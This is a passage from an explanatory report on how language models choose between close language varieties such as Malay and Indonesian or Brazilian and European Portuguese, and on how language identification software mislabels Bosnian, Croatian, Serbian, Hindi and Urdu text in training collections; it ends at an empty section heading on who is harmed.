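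Even at 64%, ChatGPT failed to recognise only 36% of the Malay sentences, but it had answered 66% of the Malay prompts in Indonesian. Nomoto then asked it to identify the 100 original prompts, giving it the codes "id" and "ms" as options, and it got every one right. Misidentification therefore cannot be the main explanation, unless ChatGPT was much worse at recognising Malay when answering a question than when asked to name the language. Nomoto acknowledges this possibility. ChatGPT does not have to name the language of a question before answering it, so the test measures its recognition only indirectly.

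Nomoto also asked ChatGPT in Javanese how to make a *kebaya*, a traditional blouse. It wrote three sentences in Javanese and then nine in Indonesian. When told to answer in Javanese, it wrote no more full sentences of Indonesian but still used some Indonesian words and phrases. OpenAI's published word counts for GPT-3, an earlier model, list only 1,448 words of Javanese, against about 13 million of Malay. ChatGPT thus began its answer in Javanese even though it could barely write the language. It could write fluent Malay, but it answered most Malay questions in Indonesian from the first sentence.

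Nomoto concluded that ChatGPT treated Javanese as a separate language and Malay as a non-standard form of Indonesian. ChatGPT was already known to answer in a language's formal standard when a user wrote in dialect, and its replies to Malay fit that pattern. Nomoto's conclusion describes ChatGPT's behaviour well, but it doesn't show how that behaviour arose, and Nomoto reports only one conversation in detail as evidence for Javanese.

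### Malay, BCMS and Hindi–Urdu since 2023

Government AI institutes have since seen a similar problem in other models. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which institutes from Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and elsewhere tested whether safety measures work outside English. They gave prompts in ten languages to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Singapore's institute reviewed the Malay replies and reported that several drifted towards Indonesian, English or even Japanese, although the prompts were clearly in Malay.

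The institute didn't count these cases, so nobody can compare them with Nomoto's 66%. Many of the prompts were also attempts to get harmful or confidential information, which is not how most people use a chatbot. The institute suggested ending each prompt in future tests with *Sila jawab dalam Bahasa Melayu* ("Please respond in Malay"), but did not report trying this.

In *Penilaian semantik model ChatGPT dalam bahasa Melayu terhadap ketepatan makna* (2026), Raja Nur Ain Afiza Raja Mahadi and Nurul Jamilah Rosly asked ChatGPT what 20 words meant "in Malay" and compared its definitions with those of Malaysia's official language agency. The definitions they print contain Malay forms such as *kenderaan* ("vehicle"), where Indonesian has *kendaraan*. But every question named Malay, so the definitions aren't evidence of which variety ChatGPT writes when the question doesn't name one. The study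 cites the 2024 version of Nomoto's finding but doesn't repeat the test.

No one appears to have published a controlled repeat of Nomoto's test on a current model, or a controlled test of which BCMS standard models write by default. A BCMS test could use requests like *Napiši slovima: 1000* and count how often models answer with the Serbian *hiljada* or the Croatian *tisuća*. A test for Hindi and Urdu would need prompts in Latin letters, because a question in Devanagari or the Urdu script already shows which language the user wants. The joint exercise did not include Hindi, Urdu or any BCMS variety.

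### Brazilian and European Portuguese

Much better measurements exist for Portuguese. It is less contested than Serbian and Croatian, since people in both Portugal and Brazil call their language Portuguese and write it in the same alphabet. But Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, a larger imbalance than between Indonesia and Malaysia.

*P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models write European or Brazilian Portuguese when the prompt favours neither. Two language experts wrote 74 short conversations, containing 203 user messages, in Portuguese that fits both standards. They chose everyday topics on which the answer would probably need words that differ between the two. In one conversation, the user's car is in the repair shop and they ask how else to get around. A helpful reply is likely to mention buses, which are *autocarros* in Portugal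 and *ônibus* in Brazil.

The researchers tested 20 models on every conversation under three conditions: with no instruction about variety, with an instruction at the start to answer in Brazilian Portuguese, and with an instruction at the start to answer in European Portuguese. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, then scored each reply from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 10 (fully European). The published scores are multiplied by ten, so they run from 0 to 100.

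To check the automatic judge's reliability, two linguists scored 200 replies on the same scale, and 88.5% of these replies were valid. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.69 between the two linguists and 0.81 between the judge and the linguists. If the researchers compared the judge with the linguists' average, that would help explain the higher figure, because an average is less erratic than one person's scores. Two smaller programs trained to separate the standards did worse, at 0.42 and 0.57.

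The judge was still off by 1.58 points out of 10 on a typical reply. Each model's overall score is more reliable because it averages over many replies, but gaps of a few points between models mean little.

Gemini-3-Flash was also one of the 20 models, so it scored its own replies. As a check, a second model, Gemma-4-31B, scored everything again. Gemini's replies written with no instruction got 63.7 from Gemini and 61.2 from Gemma. Google makes both models, so they might share some tendencies. But the two smaller programs also rated Gemini's replies as the second most European, after those of AMALIA, a model built for European Portuguese.

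| Model | No instruction | Told to write Brazilian | Told to write European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Gervásio-8B | 12.7 | 11.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| Apertus-70B | 16.1 | 8.6 | 86.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 16.6 | 10.5 | 42.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.7 | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 17.8 | 4.2 | 90.7 |
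| Apertus-8B | 20.3 | 14.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 21.9 | 4.2 | 94.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.5 | 9.6 | 88.5 |
| Gervásio-70B | 22.8 | 10.8 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.4 | 4.9 | 92.9 |
| Salamandra-7B | 34.5 | 20.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.1 | 12.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.5 | 11.9 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA-9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

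With no instruction, 14 of the 20 models scored below 25, so their default was strongly Brazilian. Only Gemini-3-Flash and AMALIA scored above 50. Several of the researchers also worked on AMALIA, and the AMALIA project helped fund the study, but the scores measure which variety a model writes, not how well it writes.

An average score near 50 doesn't show whether Gemma-4-31B wrote half its replies in each standard or mixed the two within every reply. A reader in Lisbon would find the first kind of model unpredictable, while the second would never produce a text that looked right in either country.

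A model with a strong default can still be able to write the other variety. Sabiá-4, built for Brazil, had the most Brazilian default of all, yet it scored 87.2 when told to write European Portuguese. Qwen3-8B had a similar default but reached only 32.7. The two models differ in variety control, which is how reliably a model writes the variety a user asks for and keeps to it over a conversation. AMALIA had the opposite weakness, as it still scored 34.8 when told to write Brazilian Portuguese, further from the target than any other model.

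The researchers gave the instruction only in the first message, which let them see whether its effect wore off. Over the first three turns, most models that began with strongly European replies continued that way, while those that began with less strongly European replies tended to drift towards Brazilian. Replies stayed stable when models were told to write Brazilian Portuguese or given no instruction.

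Linguists who read a sample of the replies meant to be in European Portuguese found that weaker models used Brazilian words, such as *geladeira* ("fridge"), and Brazilian grammar, such as the gerund in *estou fazendo* ("I am doing"). People in Portugal usually say *estou a fazer*. Some replies put European vocabulary into Brazilian sentences, so an instruction can change the nouns, which are easy to notice, but not the grammar.

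The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its conversations avoided technical subjects. But it shows that a model can have a strong default even when the prompt fits both standards equally well. Nomoto's experiment couldn't distinguish such a default from a failure to follow the language of the question.

### Unequal training text

Most models probably write Brazilian Portuguese because they learned from more of it than European Portuguese. Ferreira and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not vary the training text to test it. Studies of Spanish and Chinese provide some further evidence.

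A model can know one variety best even when another has more speakers. Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, gave nine models a 30-question multiple-choice test of Spanish grammar and vocabulary. They repeated it for seven varieties, each time telling the model that it came from a particular region and should choose the most natural option. All nine did best as speakers from Spain. GPT-4o got 29 questions right in that role but only 21 as a Mexican or Central American, although Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country. The researchers note that text from Spain predominates in some of the datasets used to train Spanish models.

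The result may reflect a default to Spain's variety as well as gaps in knowledge, because a model that ignored its assigned region and always answered like a Spaniard would produce much the same pattern. But the models only had to choose between options, so the test doesn't show which variety of Spanish they would write in an ordinary conversation.

Mainland China writes Chinese in simplified characters and Taiwan in traditional ones, and the two use different words for some everyday things. A pineapple, for instance, is *bōluó* on the mainland and *fènglí* in Taiwan. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models definitions of 110 such things and asked for each word 15 times in each script. They counted a term as misaligned if the model gave the other side's word at least three times. On average, 37.5 terms were misaligned when the question was in traditional characters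 and 4.4 when it was in simplified ones.

Models could also use the correct script, traditional characters, but still write the mainland word. The same mistake could happen in Serbian. Converting Croatian *kruh* ("bread") into Cyrillic produces *крух*, which uses the Serbian alphabet but is not the usual Serbian word.

Because the developers had not fully disclosed their training data, Lyu and colleagues checked word frequencies in nine public collections of Chinese text. Even in collections of traditional-character text, the mainland word was fairly common for terms that models often got wrong, but rare for terms they got right. This is better evidence for the role of data than a comparison between whole languages, because the same models succeeded on some words and failed on others. However, it is still a correlation, measured in text that stands in for the models' actual training data.

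More text in a variety doesn't always lead models to favour it, however. When the researchers asked the same models to pick an employee from a list of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names, most of them favoured the Taiwanese names. The names' popularity did not explain this, but a preference for particular characters seemed to be part of the reason.

For Malay and Indonesian, Nomoto used the word counts for GPT-3's training data, which contained about 117 million words of Indonesian and 13 million of Malay, a ratio of 8.7 to 1. This is close to the ratio of Indonesia's population to Malaysia's, but population is generally a poor guide to the amount of training data. For example, GPT-3 learned from nearly six times as much Dutch as Indonesian.

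Counts like these are only as accurate as the language labels they are based on. The software that sorted the web texts in *HPLT 3.0* (2025), for example, had no category for Serbian in Latin letters and labelled most of it Bosnian. So the data could be unequal in ways that the published figures don't show.

### From one word to a whole reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, and the software picks one. The variety of a reply becomes visible only when the model reaches a marker.

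Suppose a model has written *Dia pergi ke* ("She went to") and the next term could be either the Malay *hospital* or the Indonesian *rumah sakit*. If writers of Malay and Indonesian mention hospitals equally often, a model that reproduced the proportions in GPT-3's data would give the Indonesian term about 90% of the probability (8.7 ÷ 9.7).

Many systems choose at random according to these probabilities and would write *hospital* about one time in ten. Others always take the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding, and would write *rumah sakit* every time, even though its probability is only 90%. Ferreira and colleagues used greedy decoding for the open models in their study, so those models' scores may look more one-sided than their output would be in a chatbot that chooses at random.

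The first marker also affects the rest of the reply. Suppose Indonesian writers are 19 times as likely as Malay writers to use a particular marker. Before it appears, the odds that the text is Indonesian are 8.7 to 1. Afterwards they are 8.7 × 19, or about 165 to 1, which makes the model even more likely to continue in Indonesian. This could explain why only three of Nomoto's 100 replies were mixed. It could also explain the drift in Portuguese conversations, because every Brazilian word in an earlier reply becomes part of the text the next reply continues.

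The calculation is a simplification, and nobody has shown that models weigh markers this way. But it reveals a problem with unequal data as the whole explanation for Nomoto's result, because markers in the user's question should count too. One Malay marker of the same strength would change the odds from 8.7 to 1 in favour of Indonesian to about 2 to 1 in favour of Malay, and a second would make Malay about 40 times as likely. A model that weighed evidence like this would usually answer a clearly Malay question in Malay. Unequal data can explain why a model writes the larger variety when a prompt fits both varieties, but something else probably led ChatGPT to disregard the Malay in Nomoto's prompts.

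Some direct evidence of how models slip into the wrong language comes from replies that drift into English. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examined 15 replies by the model Command R to Chinese prompts and found nine places where it switched to English. The model tended to switch when several continuations were likely, with an average of 3.6 likely tokens at those places compared with 1.6 elsewhere.

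Close varieties should create many more places where a model might switch, because Malay *hospital* and Indonesian *rumah sakit* both fit the sentence. This is an inference, since the researchers measured only switches into English. They also found that choosing words less randomly reduced switching. That works when the word from the wrong language is less likely, but if the model already gave the Indonesian word a higher probability, a Malay user would get it even more often.

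### Training on answers

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns from examples of good answers and often from people's preferences between answers. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training on a smaller set of text.

Post-training can change the language of a model's replies. Marchisio and colleagues tested Llama 2 on prompts in six languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. Before post-training, 98.5% of its replies kept to the language of the prompt in every line, but afterwards only 6% did, mostly because the model answered in English.

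The researchers then fine-tuned their own version of Command R. Training on English examples alone lowered the share of replies in the right language from 86% to 78%, and training on English preferences lowered it further to 74%. When they made about a tenth of the examples multilingual, the share rose to 98%. This experiment shows that training examples can cause a model to answer in the wrong language.

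Something similar could have happened with Malay. If the examples included many Indonesian answers and few Malay ones, ChatGPT could have learned to answer in Indonesian whenever a question resembled it. That would explain why it ignored the markers in Nomoto's prompts, but this is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the examples. Standard tests might not have revealed the problem. Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark, for example, covers 15 languages, including Indonesian but not Malay.

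Two Portuguese models suggest that it is hard to change a model's default variety by fine-tuning it on the other one. The Gervásio models are Llama models fine-tuned on European Portuguese. With no instruction, the smaller Gervásio scored 12.7 on Ferreira and colleagues' scale, almost the same as the 12.6 of the Llama model of its size. The larger one scored 22.8, against 15.3 for the larger Llama. AMALIA, whose developers used European Portuguese in both pre-training and fine-tuning, scored 91.2.

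Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-training data and scale are critical. The comparison partly supports them, since fine-tuning on European Portuguese wasn't enough for Gervásio. But AMALIA's fine-tuning was also different, so its high score can't be attributed to pre-training alone. A cleaner experiment would pre-train two copies of one model on different mixtures of Brazilian and European Portuguese, then fine-tune both in the same way.

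A model's default can also change considerably between versions. With no instruction, Qwen3-8B scored 10.4, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 35.1. When told to write European Portuguese, the older model reached only 32.7 and the newer one 86.1. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the better control to changes in training but don't identify those changes.

### Script and meaning in Serbian

Serbian is useful for studying how a model handles script because it is written in two alphabets. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence share no tokens. If a model learned each script separately, it might not be able to use what it learned from Cyrillic text when writing in Latin letters.

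Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested this on five models from Google's Gemma 3 family. Karne used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. Karne recorded which features were active at the end of each sentence. For each pair of sentences compared, Karne then divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. The result is 0 if the sentences share no active features and 1 if they share all of them.

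| Sentences compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Serbian sentence in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 |

A sentence written in both scripts shared slightly more active features than a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, where the overlap averaged about 0.54. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, so larger models seem to represent meaning more independently of the script. But the overlap is still well short of 1, so the script still affects which features are active.

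The study used only 30 sets of sentences and one family of models. Karne didn't switch any features on or off to see whether the models' output changed, so the results don't show that the shared features affect what a model writes. The study also didn't measure which script or variety the models write in.

Still, if meaning is largely separate from script, a model could learn a fact from a Cyrillic newspaper and state it in Latin letters. Its default script would then be weak evidence of which texts it had learned from. The same may be true of vocabulary. A model asked to write out 1000 as a word might represent the number in much the same way for Serbian and Croatian, and choose between *hiljada* and *tisuća* only when producing the word. Karne's comparison can't confirm this, because it used the same Serbian words in both scripts.

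## How well can software tell such languages apart?

Developers who collect training text from the web can't read billions of pages, so they use software to label the language of each one. The labels determine which pages count as Croatian or Malay, and therefore how much of each language a model learns from. The software rarely confuses Croatian with Finnish but often confuses it with Bosnian. Some of the sentences it gets wrong have no single right label.

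### How a fastText classifier works

*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes fastText as the de facto standard for sorting large collections of text. A fastText classifier splits a text into words and short sequences of letters. For example, *mlijeko*, the Croatian word for "milk", contains the three-letter sequences *mli*, *lij*, *ije*, *jek* and *eko*. During training, the classifier learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word and sequence.

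To label a new text, it adds up the embeddings of all these pieces and passes the sum through a linear layer, which has one set of weights for each language. If the embeddings are v₁ to vₙ and the weights for Croatian are w, the score for Croatian is:

w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) = w·v₁ + w·v₂ + … + w·vₙ

Each piece adds a fixed amount to a language's score, whatever words surround it. The classifier then converts the scores into probabilities and picks the most likely language.

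Such simple arithmetic is fast. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) timed eight language identification tools. The fastText classifier OpenLID-v2 labelled a million samples in 76 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro chip.

The method works well for distant languages because nearly every word and letter sequence is evidence for the right one. Letter sequences also help with unfamiliar words. A classifier that has learned to associate *ije* with Croatian and Bosnian can use that sequence as evidence even in a word that wasn't in its training data.

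Serbian and Bosnian share most of their words, and these shared words should add about the same amount to each language's score. In practice they may favour one language slightly, because the training texts came from different sources and covered different subjects. Suppose *mleko*, the Serbian spelling of "milk", puts Serbian 2 points ahead, but twenty shared words each favour Bosnian by 0.15 points. Together the shared words favour Bosnian by 3 points, so the classifier labels the text Bosnian, although a person would have recognised it as Serbian from *mleko* alone.

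### Results for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian

Researchers use three measures to describe how well a classifier handles a language such as Bosnian:

- **Recall** is the share of Bosnian texts that the classifier labels Bosnian.
- **Precision** is the share of texts with the Bosnian label that really are Bosnian.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of texts in other languages that the classifier labels Bosnian.

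F1 combines precision and recall into one score. On FLORES+, the clean translated sentences that Antall and Saha used to compare Malay and Indonesian, a classifier called GlotLID averages an F1 of 96.5 out of 100 over the languages it covers. On web text that volunteers labelled by hand, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found an average of 68.6. The two averages cover different languages, but other tools also tended to do worse on web text. Little can be inferred about BCMS from either average, because a few poor results barely change an average over a hundred or more languages, and the web test includes no Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian.

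Fedorova and colleagues therefore tested OpenLID-v3, which they released in February 2026, on three sets of BCMS text. The Twitter set has about 123 items, each containing many posts by one user. The parliamentary set has 2,600 sentences from debates. For the web set, a native Croatian speaker corrected labels that the previous version, OpenLID-v2, had apparently got wrong. OpenLID-v3 has no label for Montenegrin.

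| Test set | Language | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | Bosnian | 76% | 37% | 23% |
| Twitter users | Croatian | 55% | 80% | 2.6% |
| Twitter users | Serbian (Latin) | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| Parliament | Bosnian | 48% | 12% | 22% |
| Parliament | Croatian | 79% | 87% | 13% |
| Parliament | Serbian (Latin) | 54% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Web | Bosnian | 40% | 5% | 15% |
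| Web | Croatian | 86% | 43% | 3% |
| Web | Serbian (Latin) | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The web set contains only five Bosnian and seven Croatian texts, so its percentages for those languages mean little. But in all three sets, OpenLID-v3 is usually wrong when it labels a text Bosnian. When it labels a text Serbian it is nearly always right, but in each set it misses about half or more of the Serbian texts.

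OpenLID-v3 also rejects its best guess when the probability is below 0.5. This can easily happen with close languages, because the model splits the probability between them. On Twitter, it missed 65 of the 94 Serbian users but wrongly applied the Bosnian and Croatian labels only 30 times in all. More than half of the missed Serbian users must therefore have received neither label.

Precision also depends on how common a language is. On Twitter, OpenLID-v3 had a precision of 37% for Bosnian, partly because Bosnian made up about 15% of the labels in the test. Suppose instead that someone runs it on 10,000 BCMS texts, of which 2% are Bosnian:

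- Of the 200 Bosnian texts, it finds 76%, or 152.
- Of the 9,800 other texts, it wrongly labels 23%, or 2,254, as Bosnian.
- Precision is 152 ÷ (152 + 2,254), or about 6%.

The classifier hasn't changed, but about 94% of the texts in the resulting "Bosnian" collection are in another language. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it would need a false positive rate below 0.2%. The problem also affects languages with no close relatives. Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Caswell and others, whose classifier had a median F1 of 98% on test data but a median precision of 5% when people checked the collections it had produced from the web.

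GlotLID did worse than OpenLID-v3 on most of the Twitter measures. Its false positive rate for Bosnian was 42%, though it found more of the Croatian users. Fedorova and colleagues also report that the two classifiers never agreed about a Twitter user, but their recall figures rule this out. OpenLID-v3 correctly labelled 12 of the 22 Croatian users and GlotLID 17, so they must have agreed on at least seven. The classifiers clearly disagree a great deal, but the reported zero probably comes from a mistake in how the researchers combined the results.

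### Causes of the errors

Fedorova and colleagues also examined parliamentary sentences that OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID, used together, failed to label correctly. They took up to 50 examples of each kind of confusion, such as Serbian labeled as Bosnian, and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Ungrammatical or very colloquial sentence | 22.5% |
| Other or unknown, despite clear markers | 22.2% |
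| Lexical overlap (words common to two of the languages) | 20.5% |
| Total ambiguity (no clear markers) | 19.9% |
| Names of people, places or institutions | 6.1% |
| Older Serbo-Croatian forms | 5.8% |
| Confusion over the word *da* | 1.7% |
| Speaker using a minority language | 1.2% |

Because the researchers sampled rare and common confusions almost equally, these shares don't show how often each cause occurs among all errors.

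The cases of lexical overlap resemble the invented example with *mleko*. A Serbian sentence with clearly Serbian spellings such as *videti* ("to see") may still get the Bosnian label if it also contains words like *obavezno* ("obligatory"). Bosnian and Serbian share *obavezno*, while Croatian has *obvezatno*, so the word is evidence against Croatian but doesn't distinguish the other two. The spelling of *videti* should therefore have determined the label.

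The word *da* can also mislead software that adds up evidence from separate pieces of a text. It appears in the Serbian future *ću da kupim* ("I will buy"), but it means "that" in all the BCMS standards. The software sometimes labeled Croatian sentences as Serbian when they contained several ordinary uses of *da*, as in *ne sumnjam da* ("I do not doubt that").

Better training data might correct many of these errors, especially in sentences with clear markers, but it can't help much with the 19.9% that have none.

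### Serbian in the Bosnian training data

The classifier OpenLID-v2 had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so it labelled much of that text as Bosnian in *HPLT 3.0*. Fluent speakers later inspected samples of the collection in 23 languages, and the results suggested that 66% to 75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. The estimate was 6% to 12% for Croatian and no more than 1% for Czech or German. Fedorova and colleagues estimated that about half of the Bosnian collection was Serbian.

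Training a model on this collection would expose it to *hleb* ("bread") and *mleko* ("milk") under the Bosnian label far more often than Bosnians write them. Adding more text from the same source would not help, because the new text would contain the same mistake.

OpenLID-v3 has a label for Serbian in Latin letters. For the next release, HPLT 4.0, the developers decided to keep a label only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed on it. In the parliamentary test, requiring agreement raised the precision of the Serbian label from 95% to 98% but lowered recall from 54% to 29%. In the web test, the two agreed on only 4 of the 110 Serbian texts. HPLT 4.0 may therefore have much cleaner Serbian text in Latin letters but leave out most of what is on the web.

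Another option is to use web addresses. *CLASSLA-web* (2024), which collected South Slavic web text, first identified BCMS as a single macrolanguage, then separated the languages by national domain, assuming that pages on *.hr* sites are mostly Croatian. This avoids having to find markers in every text, but it counts a Serbian newspaper published in Croatia as Croatian. It also can't separate the three official languages of Bosnia, whose sites share the ending *.ba*.

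Addresses ending in *.com* don't indicate a country, so the developers used a specialised BCMS classifier for pages at these addresses in the second version. They also tried asking large language models to identify the language but found the classifier more reliable, according to *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026).

In a broader comparison, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5 had an F1 of 91.8 on 76 widely supported languages, compared with 93.5 for GlotLID. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Language models can also do well when there are few languages to choose from and the text contains many distinguishing markers, as when ChatGPT correctly identified all 100 of Nomoto's Malay prompts.

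### Sentences with no single right label

A shared sentence is one that is correct in both varieties, such as *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem") in Czech and Slovak. Most classifiers must still assign such a sentence a single label, and it is useful to know which one they assign.

Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, collected shared sentences for four pairs of European languages. They found words that were among the 10,000 most frequent in both languages of a pair, and looked for sentences made only of these words. Native speakers or advanced students then checked whether the sentences were valid in each language. The researchers ran four identification tools on the results. For two of the pairs, the tools divided the shared sentences as follows:

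| Tool | Czech | Slovak | Portuguese | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLID | 91% | 9% | 68% | 31% |
| GlotLID | 83% | 17% | 97% | 2% |
| FastText (general model) | 38% | 62% | 85% | 15% |
| GCLD3 | 71% | 21% | 50% | 47% |

The tools labelled the remaining sentences as some other language. None of the labels in the table is wrong, but the tools usually favour the language with more speakers. GlotLID would label nearly all of these shared sentences as Portuguese, so a Galician collection built with it would contain too large a share of sentences with distinctive markers. CHALIS has no BCMS, Hindi–Urdu or Malay–Indonesian pair, so the size of the effect for those languages is unknown.

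Tichý and Libovický also converted Serbian text from Cyrillic to Latin letters, which they treat as a kind of noise, like removing accents. All four tools then failed to identify the language, even though Serbian is ordinarily written in Latin letters too.

Native speakers can also fail on hard sentences. Goutte, Léger and colleagues (2016), in *Discriminating Similar Languages*, analysed two competitions in which programs labelled short news excerpts. The best program in 2015 labelled 95.5% of excerpts correctly, choosing among 13 languages and varieties and a category for other languages. Malay and Indonesian were fairly easy to tell apart with enough data, and a simple program improved little after 10,000 training examples of each. For Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, it was still improving at 20,000. These results are much better than those for Twitter, probably because the programs were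 trained and tested on similar news text.

All 22 entries in the 2015 competition misidentified the language of the same 24 sentences, 16 of which were from the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian group. The researchers gave 12 of the 16 to six native speakers: one Bosnian, two Croats and three Serbs. On average they got two right, and the best got three. Random guessing among three languages would average four. For five of the 12 sentences, nobody identified the language correctly.

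The researchers had chosen sentences that every program got wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how well people do on ordinary text. The result may mean that the wording pointed to the wrong language, or that some of the official labels were wrong, which the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out.

Speakers may also disagree because they know their own variety better than the other. One sentence in the Portuguese part of the experiment was about a footballer at a Brazilian club. All eight Brazilians correctly said it was European Portuguese, but both Portuguese participants said it was Brazilian. The Brazilians probably noticed *médio* ("midfielder") and *época* ("season"), which Brazilian sports writers don't use. These words were normal to the Portuguese participants, and the club names may have misled them.

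Some tests use labels based on country rather than language. A single annotator originally labelled the BCMS Twitter set by assigning each user to one country, according to *A multilabel dataset for distinguishing Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin, and Serbian* (2024). The labels in the parliamentary set come from the country of the parliament. If a member of Croatia's Serb minority speaks Serbian in the Croatian parliament, the label is still Croatian, and a classifier that answers "Serbian" is marked wrong. Fedorova and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, but a test based on country would also penalise a perfect classifier whenever it assigned a sentence the languages share to the wrong country.

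### Allowing more than one label

Software can avoid this forced choice by giving a sentence several labels. In *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023), Keleg and Magdy suggest deciding separately for each dialect whether the sentence is valid in it. People can usually judge this for their own dialect, but find it hard to say in which other countries a sentence would be valid.

Judging each variety separately also makes it easier to add one later. If a BCMS dataset left out Montenegrin, its makers could ask Montenegrins to judge the existing sentences and keep everyone else's answers. With a single label per sentence, they would have to reconsider every label, because Montenegrin might now be the better choice.

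Sentences valid in more than one variety are common enough to affect classification. Lopetegui, Riabi and Seddah (2024), in *Common Ground, Diverse Roots*, used a set of news sentences from Spain and Argentina, 38% of which annotators could not assign to either variety. For Fedorova and colleagues, a Norwegian speaker rechecked web samples in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and found that 40% were also valid in the other, Bokmål. In Arabic, Keleg and Magdy found that most of a single-label classifier's apparent false positives were not errors, because the sentences were also valid in the predicted dialect.

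The classifiers still do poorly on BCMS under more generous scoring. Miletić and Miletić's version of the Twitter set allows several labels per user. Fedorova and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of them, but OpenLID-v3 scored only 46% and GlotLID 41%. When a prediction had to match the full set of labels, the scores fell to 41% and 33%. Both classifiers gave only one label, so these results don't show how well a classifier trained to give several would do.

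Training such a classifier is difficult because most existing data has only one label per text. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) points out that many sentences from other countries would also be valid in Egypt. A classifier trained to treat only sentences from Egypt as valid Egyptian Arabic would learn to reject them.

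Lopetegui and colleagues tried to find shared sentences automatically. They trained a classifier on data with one label per sentence, then ranked the sentences by how uncertain its predictions were during training. Of the 500 top-ranked news sentences, 63% were shared, compared with 39% of a random selection. The ranking could help people decide which sentences to check first, but it can't replace checking, because the top 500 included only about a quarter of all the shared sentences.

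Even a complete set of labels wouldn't tell a chatbot whether to answer *Napiši slovima: 1000* with *hiljada* or *tisuća*.

### Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters

*Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, 2023) presents a test of how well software identifies the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, including Hindi and Urdu. The best programs were right nearly 99% of the time on text in native scripts, but only about 80% of the time on text in Latin letters, which was available for 20 of the languages.

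Spelling causes much of the difficulty. The programs learned from text that other software had converted into Latin letters, and that software always spelled a given word the same way, while people are much less consistent. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, made the training text more realistic by choosing at random among several likely spellings each time a word appeared. The Hindi word for "last", for example, could be *pichhale*, *pichale* or *pichle*.

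This raised a fastText classifier's recall from 60% to 86% for Hindi and from 43% to 65% for Urdu, and improved precision for both. Adding some real web text brought accuracy on the whole test to 92%. The fastText classifier did slightly better than a much larger neural network trained on the same text, so the quality of the training data mattered more than the size of the classifier.

Even so, the improved classifier missed about a third of the Urdu sentences. The texts that both it and the original classifier got wrong had a median length of three words, and many were names or contained English. Some of the longer misclassified texts could belong to either language. For example, the improved classifier chose Hindi for *jinhein ham dekh kar jeete the Nasir* ("those whom we lived by seeing, Nasir"). The official label is Urdu, but a Hindi speaker could say the same thing.

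Everyday messages may be even harder to classify. The Hindi and Urdu test sentences came from Wikipedia, and people then typed them in Latin letters. A text message about dinner would usually be shorter and less formal, with fewer signs of which language it is.

Real messages in Latin letters are also scarce in training collections. Developers often discard text when a classifier is unsure of its language, and Benton and colleagues warn that this can perpetuate the scarcity, because later classifiers are trained on the same collections.

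Software can't use differences in script to identify spoken languages. *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Speech Encoders and Training Objectives* (2026) tested two systems on recordings of Indian languages, and both often confused Hindi with Urdu. One, based on the FastConformer model, labelled almost all the Urdu recordings as Hindi.

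## Whom does the wrong variety harm, and how?

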